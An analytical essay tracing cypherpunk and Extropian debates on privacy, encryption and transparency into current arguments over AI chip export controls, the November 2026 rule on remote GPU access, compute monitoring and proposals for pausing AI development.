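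Chaum accepted that organisations had a real problem, since everyone pays for bad cheques and false insurance claims. He expected them to ask for identity cards and more closely linked records, and he proposed pseudonyms instead. If a bank knows Alice only as 451 and a shop knows her only as 314, they can't match their files. Each could still limit her to one pseudonym and hold her responsible for what she did under it. She would keep the pseudonyms on a small computer she had bought or built herself, with nothing on it hidden from her.

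He also described a way to send a message that nobody can trace. Two friends take you to dinner, and the waiter says that one of the three of you has already paid. Your friends toss a coin where you can't see it. Each then announces the result, except that a friend who paid announces the opposite. If they agree, neither of them paid, so you did. If they disagree, one of them paid, but you can't tell which, because heads and tails were equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help, since the announcements contain no information about which friend paid.

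By 1997 most cypherpunks assumed that more privacy would be good. That March, Wei Dai asked them why. Tim May answered that privacy is a boundary people settle on without negotiating, like animals' territories, because forcing their way into each other's homes isn't worth it. Dai (1997), in *Re: "why privacy" revisited*, replied that this explained why privacy exists but not whether people would be better off with more of it.

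His doubt came from economics. Suppose half of all job applicants would produce $60,000 a year and half would produce $40,000, and an employer who can't tell them apart offers everyone $50,000. A good worker who could earn $55,000 working for herself turns the job down, and she and the employer together miss out on the extra $5,000 she would have produced there. In April, Dai accepted in "some arguments for privacy" that less privacy would help above-average workers and hurt the others.

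In the same post, Dai made two arguments for privacy. He first imagined a camera in every room, broadcasting to the internet, so that people had to consider how every trivial action would affect their reputation. Bill Frantz (1997), in *Re: some arguments for privacy*, thought people would adjust their expectations and only those far from the norm would suffer. For his second argument, Dai supposed that spying might become much cheaper than hiding. Governments would then pass laws against spreading personal information, but they and other organisations with enough resources would still be able to get it. He was again asking whether attack or defence was cheaper, and he thought tools protected people in a way that laws could not.

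Greg Broiles (1997), another subscriber, thought economics left out the main point, which was that it is very hard to control people without monitoring them, so whatever others can't learn about someone leaves that person some freedom to act. This argument applies directly to AI, because a government has to be able to monitor large training runs to stop a dangerous one, and monitoring them all gives it power over everyone who wants to build AI.

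### Brin's proposal that everyone watch everyone

The science-fiction writer David Brin thought the cypherpunks would lose. In a December 1996 *Wired* article, and later in his book *The Transparent Society*, he argued that cameras and databases would spread whatever people did, but that ordinary people could still insist on watching the police, officials and company directors in return.

Finney told the Extropians that Brin thought privacy was evil. Brin (1996) replied on the list, in *Re: Brin on Privacy*, that he loved his privacy but expected to lose it to people with better technology. He thought armour would be useless against them, so he wanted "a light saber". He wrote that every tyranny had depended on keeping outsiders from seeing what its rulers did, and challenged the cypherpunks to name one case where hiding the poor had made them freer.

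Finney offered several examples. He said that people leave small towns for the anonymity of a city and gain the freedom to live as they like. In Nazi Germany, officials identified Jews before murdering them. Burmese resistance fighters had written to his company to say that its privacy software had saved lives. He also cited the American Revolution, arguing that colonists used to being left alone would not accept British rule, though he admitted that other beliefs had contributed. The Burmese example is his best answer to Brin, because the resistance could not make that government transparent and could only hide from it.

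Finney worried most that Brin might want to restrict encryption. He recalled a draft of Brin's book in which Brin suggested forbidding messages the average person couldn't read, while questioning whether this was practical. Brin said Finney had his views backwards. A week later Brin distinguished ordinary privacy, which he refused to do without, from "Strong Privacy", which relies on encryption and secrecy to hide things that others might reasonably want to see.

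In *Brin on Privacy*, Hanson (1996) agreed that a huge loss of privacy was coming. But he asked why Brin thought people could not keep cameras off the streets but could choose to put them in police stations. Brin replied that he had read the question several times and didn't understand it.

Dai raised much the same difficulty in November 1997. He distinguished a surveillance society, where only the government can spy, from a transparent society, where everyone can. He thought the world would be better if everyone wore an implant that let others read their thoughts and memories, because nobody would waste effort hiding things. He was less sure about Brin's transparent society, in which people could still hide things, but with more difficulty. The next day Dai asked who would pay for all the cameras and codebreaking and then give the results away. He concluded that campaigning for a transparent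 society made a surveillance society much more likely and hardly changed the small chance of a transparent one.

Damien Sullivan (1997) defended Brin and didn't much mind someone keeping a file on him if he had an equivalent file on them and on those in power. He also thought that rich people who paid for secrecy would attract attention. He didn't explain in either reply how ordinary people would get the files on the powerful.

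In an August 1998 discussion on the Cryptography list, Metzger said he would not support such a society until every American could watch on television what was happening inside Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency. Like Metzger, Finney feared that the cameras would go up everywhere except where the powerful worked. Earlier that day, Finney had seen some appeal in laws that nobody could escape, including the people who passed them. He also saw that a majority could start enforcing laws that people routinely ignored.

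In March 1999 May wrote that he really did dislike Brin. Trei passed on the message while trying to identify an old story, which he remembered as a dystopia, about a society where anyone could look through any camera. Finney (2001) pointed out in *Transparent society* that everyone already lives with a mixture of privacy and openness.

The forecast has held up better than the proposal, since cameras have spread but the public cannot watch the National Security Agency's headquarters at Fort Meade on television. In *Privacy and Policy*, Hanson asked whether online privacy could replace ordinary privacy, and argued that people would not make the sacrifices a fully anonymous life online requires. By 2008 Finney found it hard to deny that privacy in public was "an endangered species at best".

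### The rule of November 2026

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, is meant to stop this. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in its guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

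"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of several buildings.

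Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think the risk of diversion to China is unusually high. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

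BIS (2026) called the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips" and gave national security as the reason for the rule. Its announcement doesn't mention the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. The rule doesn't limit the size of the models that American, British or Japanese companies can train. Its aim is to keep China behind, not to stop the race to build more powerful AI.

### The old premises, one by one

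The cypherpunk case against encryption controls relied on facts about software. Most of those facts do not apply to chips, but a trained AI model is software.

| | Encryption program | AI chip | Trained AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing |
| Who can make the original | A programmer at home | A handful of companies | A developer with thousands of chips |
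| Main effect on other people | Hides messages from them | Depends on what it runs | Can help or harm them |
| Result of one leak | Anyone can have it | One buyer gets one chip | Anyone can have it |

The last row matters most for enforcement. Once somebody had posted PGP to the internet, stopping further copies achieved nothing, whereas each seizure of chips leaves the buyer with less computing power. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Cutting off both completely would deprive China of that share unless it could replace the chips. But chip controls can slow a country down even when some chips get through.

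American export policy now treats chips and models differently. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, tried to control both chips and the weights of certain advanced models that their developers kept private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The November rule formally removed the control on weights and kept the controls on chips. This is weak evidence that officials accepted the cypherpunk argument that governments can't control files, because the government never enforced any of the framework and announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied countries, that it would not.

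The cypherpunks also assumed that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. This was never entirely true, as May's own predictions about murder markets show, but an encrypted message can't hurt anyone by itself. AI can do direct harm if it is able to break into computers or help design a weapon. It can also protect people by finding flaws in their software before an attacker does, so the objection is to some uses of chips, not to the chips themselves. Licensing chip shipments only limits who has enough computing power, which restricts harmful and protective uses alike.

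May's claim that a ban would require a police state is also weaker for AI, at least for now. Officials would have had to control nearly every computer to stop encryption. They can find the largest training runs without searching homes, because those runs happen in large data centres, which use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide.

### Where the critics still have a case

That advantage may not last. Chip controls are better at delaying a capability than at preventing it for good, because programmers can find ways to train equally able models with less computing. Suppose they cut the computing needed by two thirds every year. A model that needs 16,000 chips today would need about 590 in three years, which is below the limit in the November rule, and about seven in seven years. A government that still wanted to keep that ability from everyone would have to track machines small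 enough to fit in a cupboard, and May's argument would apply again.

Cypherpunks also argued that one tolerant country is enough to get around controls. This is half true for chips, because a tolerant country probably can't make them but can host them. Grunewald describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. American officials also suspect it of smuggling some chips into China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling while he lobbied to sell more chips to China. When only a few companies supply a product, a government has fewer places to watch, but it also depends on companies that profit from each sale.

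The rule on remote use makes data centre operators collect information about their customers, a problem Chaum would have recognised. The limit applies to the total computing that a data centre provides to all the companies covered, so an operator can't know whether it is near the limit without finding out who its customers are and who owns them. Files on corporate customers are much less intrusive than files on everyone's shopping, but if the limit falls as training becomes cheaper, operators will need to identify smaller and smaller customers. Some proposals go further and would have chips report what they are doing through remote attestation. Chaum wanted owners to be able to inspect everything in their computers, which they couldn't do if a chip reported to the government in a way that was hidden from them.

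Critics also worry about powers that outlast their purpose. Encryption rules from the Cold War were still weakening ordinary web software in the 1990s. Chip controls that first targeted China now cover shipments to Brazil, and Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The White House has also had unusual influence over the process. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written.

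However, the US government has loosened chip controls as well as tightened them since 2022. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the Nvidia H200 and less advanced chips. Officials would now judge each licence application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it. Ten months later, the government tightened the rules on renting. Someone who wants chip controls to prevent a catastrophe should find the loosening almost as worrying as permanent powers, because a government that relaxes controls for the sake of trade may do so at the worst moment.

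Metzger's condition about Fort Meade is a good test for any stricter system. A pause that inspected companies but exempted military and intelligence data centres would leave the most capable AI with the people who already have the most power. The November rule fails this test because it governs exports and wasn't meant to restrain the American government. An international pause would have to pass it, but no state has yet offered to let foreign inspectors into its intelligence agencies.

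### What people on both lists have said about chips and monitoring

Finney and May both died before the first of these chip controls. Among the others, Metzger's organisation has come closest to taking a position on them. In unsigned comments in March 2025, it accepted export rules narrowly aimed at adversaries. Those comments came 20 months before the new rule, and a rule that requires licences for Singapore and Brazil is probably not narrowly aimed at adversaries.

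Hanson argued in 2026 against giving any committee the power to stop AI research everywhere. His objection applies to monitoring training runs to enforce a pause, but not to an export rule that leaves most of the world free to continue. He might judge such a rule as he judged wiretaps, by comparing its costs with what it achieves. Developers could agree to monitoring by the independent evaluators that Miller and his co-authors propose, without a state forcing them.

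Around the turn of 2026 Dai counted inspection systems among the advantages of an early pause, but that does not mean he supports existing chip controls. He could well oppose the November rule because it slows China while American companies carry on, and he has argued against racing to build AI first since the days of SL4. He could also welcome it, since a pause would need a register of chips anyway. Szabo's general distrust of central institutions does not show what he thinks of chip controls either.

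### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and More

Extropians who were not known as cypherpunks provide a rough comparison. Yudkowsky's opinions have changed the most. In 1996 he looked forward to the Singularity. He then spent years on Friendly AI, and later decided that nobody would solve the problem in time. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on non-compliant data centres.

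His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more specific about hardware. It suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This limit is about a hundredth of the one in the November rule and would affect university laboratories and small firms as well as large companies. The book also proposes a ban on publishing research that makes AI more efficient. Yudkowsky needs both measures because more efficient training would otherwise defeat any limit on chips. But the publishing ban would revive the dispute over encryption code, in which the cypherpunks argued that the government was trying to license speech.

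Bostrom gave a more general argument for control in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a country of 100 million people would have 100 potential attackers, and punishing them afterwards would be useless.

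Bostrom thought that surviving such a discovery might require extremely effective preventive policing and a way for countries to act together. As an illustration, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software and officers checked for dangerous activity. He did not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledged that a despot could misuse it. The system resembles the surveillance society that Dai feared in 1997 far more than Brin's, because the watchers see everyone while the public mostly doesn't see them.

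Whether AI calls for anything like the tags depends on how much it costs to build dangerous AI. While only large data centres can produce it, inspectors can watch the data centres and leave everyone else alone. If it becomes cheap enough to build at home, Bostrom's argument implies watching homes. Someone who hates the idea of the tags therefore has a reason to support limits on large data centres, provided they think people would use the time gained to develop better defences. Otherwise, the limits would only postpone the choice between watching homes and accepting the danger.

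Max More, the founder of the Extropian movement, takes the opposite side from Yudkowsky. The two debated online on 9 January 2026, joined by Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, also veterans of the Extropians' list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) recounts the debate, and its writer describes himself as firmly in the pro-AI camp. More argued that people ignore the risk of not using advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might prevent that.

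His argument allows a rough calculation. About 40 million people a year die of age-related causes, so if advanced AI would end ageing at once, a ten-year delay would lead to about 400 million deaths. That is 5% of the eight billion people alive, so a ten-year pause would save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points. Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is close to certain without a halt, would easily accept such a pause, while Hanson, who put the chance of doom below 1%, would reject it. The threshold is lower for anyone who also counts future generations or doubts that AI would cure ageing so quickly.

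Yudkowsky again defended a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He said he would call the result a success if humanity survived, even if the policy started a conventional war. Other participants preferred a "technological immune system" made up of several layers of imperfect safeguards, such as vaccines against engineered diseases and AI systems that defend people against other AI systems. This approach resembles Miller's plan and the cypherpunks' preference for tools, and like them it works only where defence can keep up with attack.

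The debate also touched on a half-serious "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If it fell from 140 to 120, which would take 30 years, the number of people clever enough to do it would rise about 24-fold. Nobody has measured such a decline, but the joke illustrates Bostrom's worry. It also illustrates why an immune system might struggle, because the defenders would have to stop every one of a growing number of attackers.

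We can't infer More's view of chip controls from his argument against delaying AI. He could oppose a pause and still accept export controls, because a rule that slows only China delays the arrival of advanced AI very little if American companies are in the lead. Dai could likewise support a pause and reject the controls.

Membership of the cypherpunks' list predicts very little about someone's position on AI restrictions. Of the people who were on both lists, Dai wants a pause and Metzger campaigns against restrictions. Of those known only as Extropians, Yudkowsky wants an enforced halt and More opposes one. There are also too few people to detect any but a very strong pattern. Even if three cypherpunks and three other Extropians had split perfectly, with each group on its own side, a split that neat would happen by chance one time in ten.

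People's expectations of AI predict their positions much better. Yudkowsky and Dai believe that a mistake with advanced AI could be impossible to correct, while Hanson and Metzger expect people to learn from mistakes as they have with other technologies. People with either belief can distrust the state. Dai wants a pause partly because he fears totalitarianism, and Metzger opposes controls for much the same reason.
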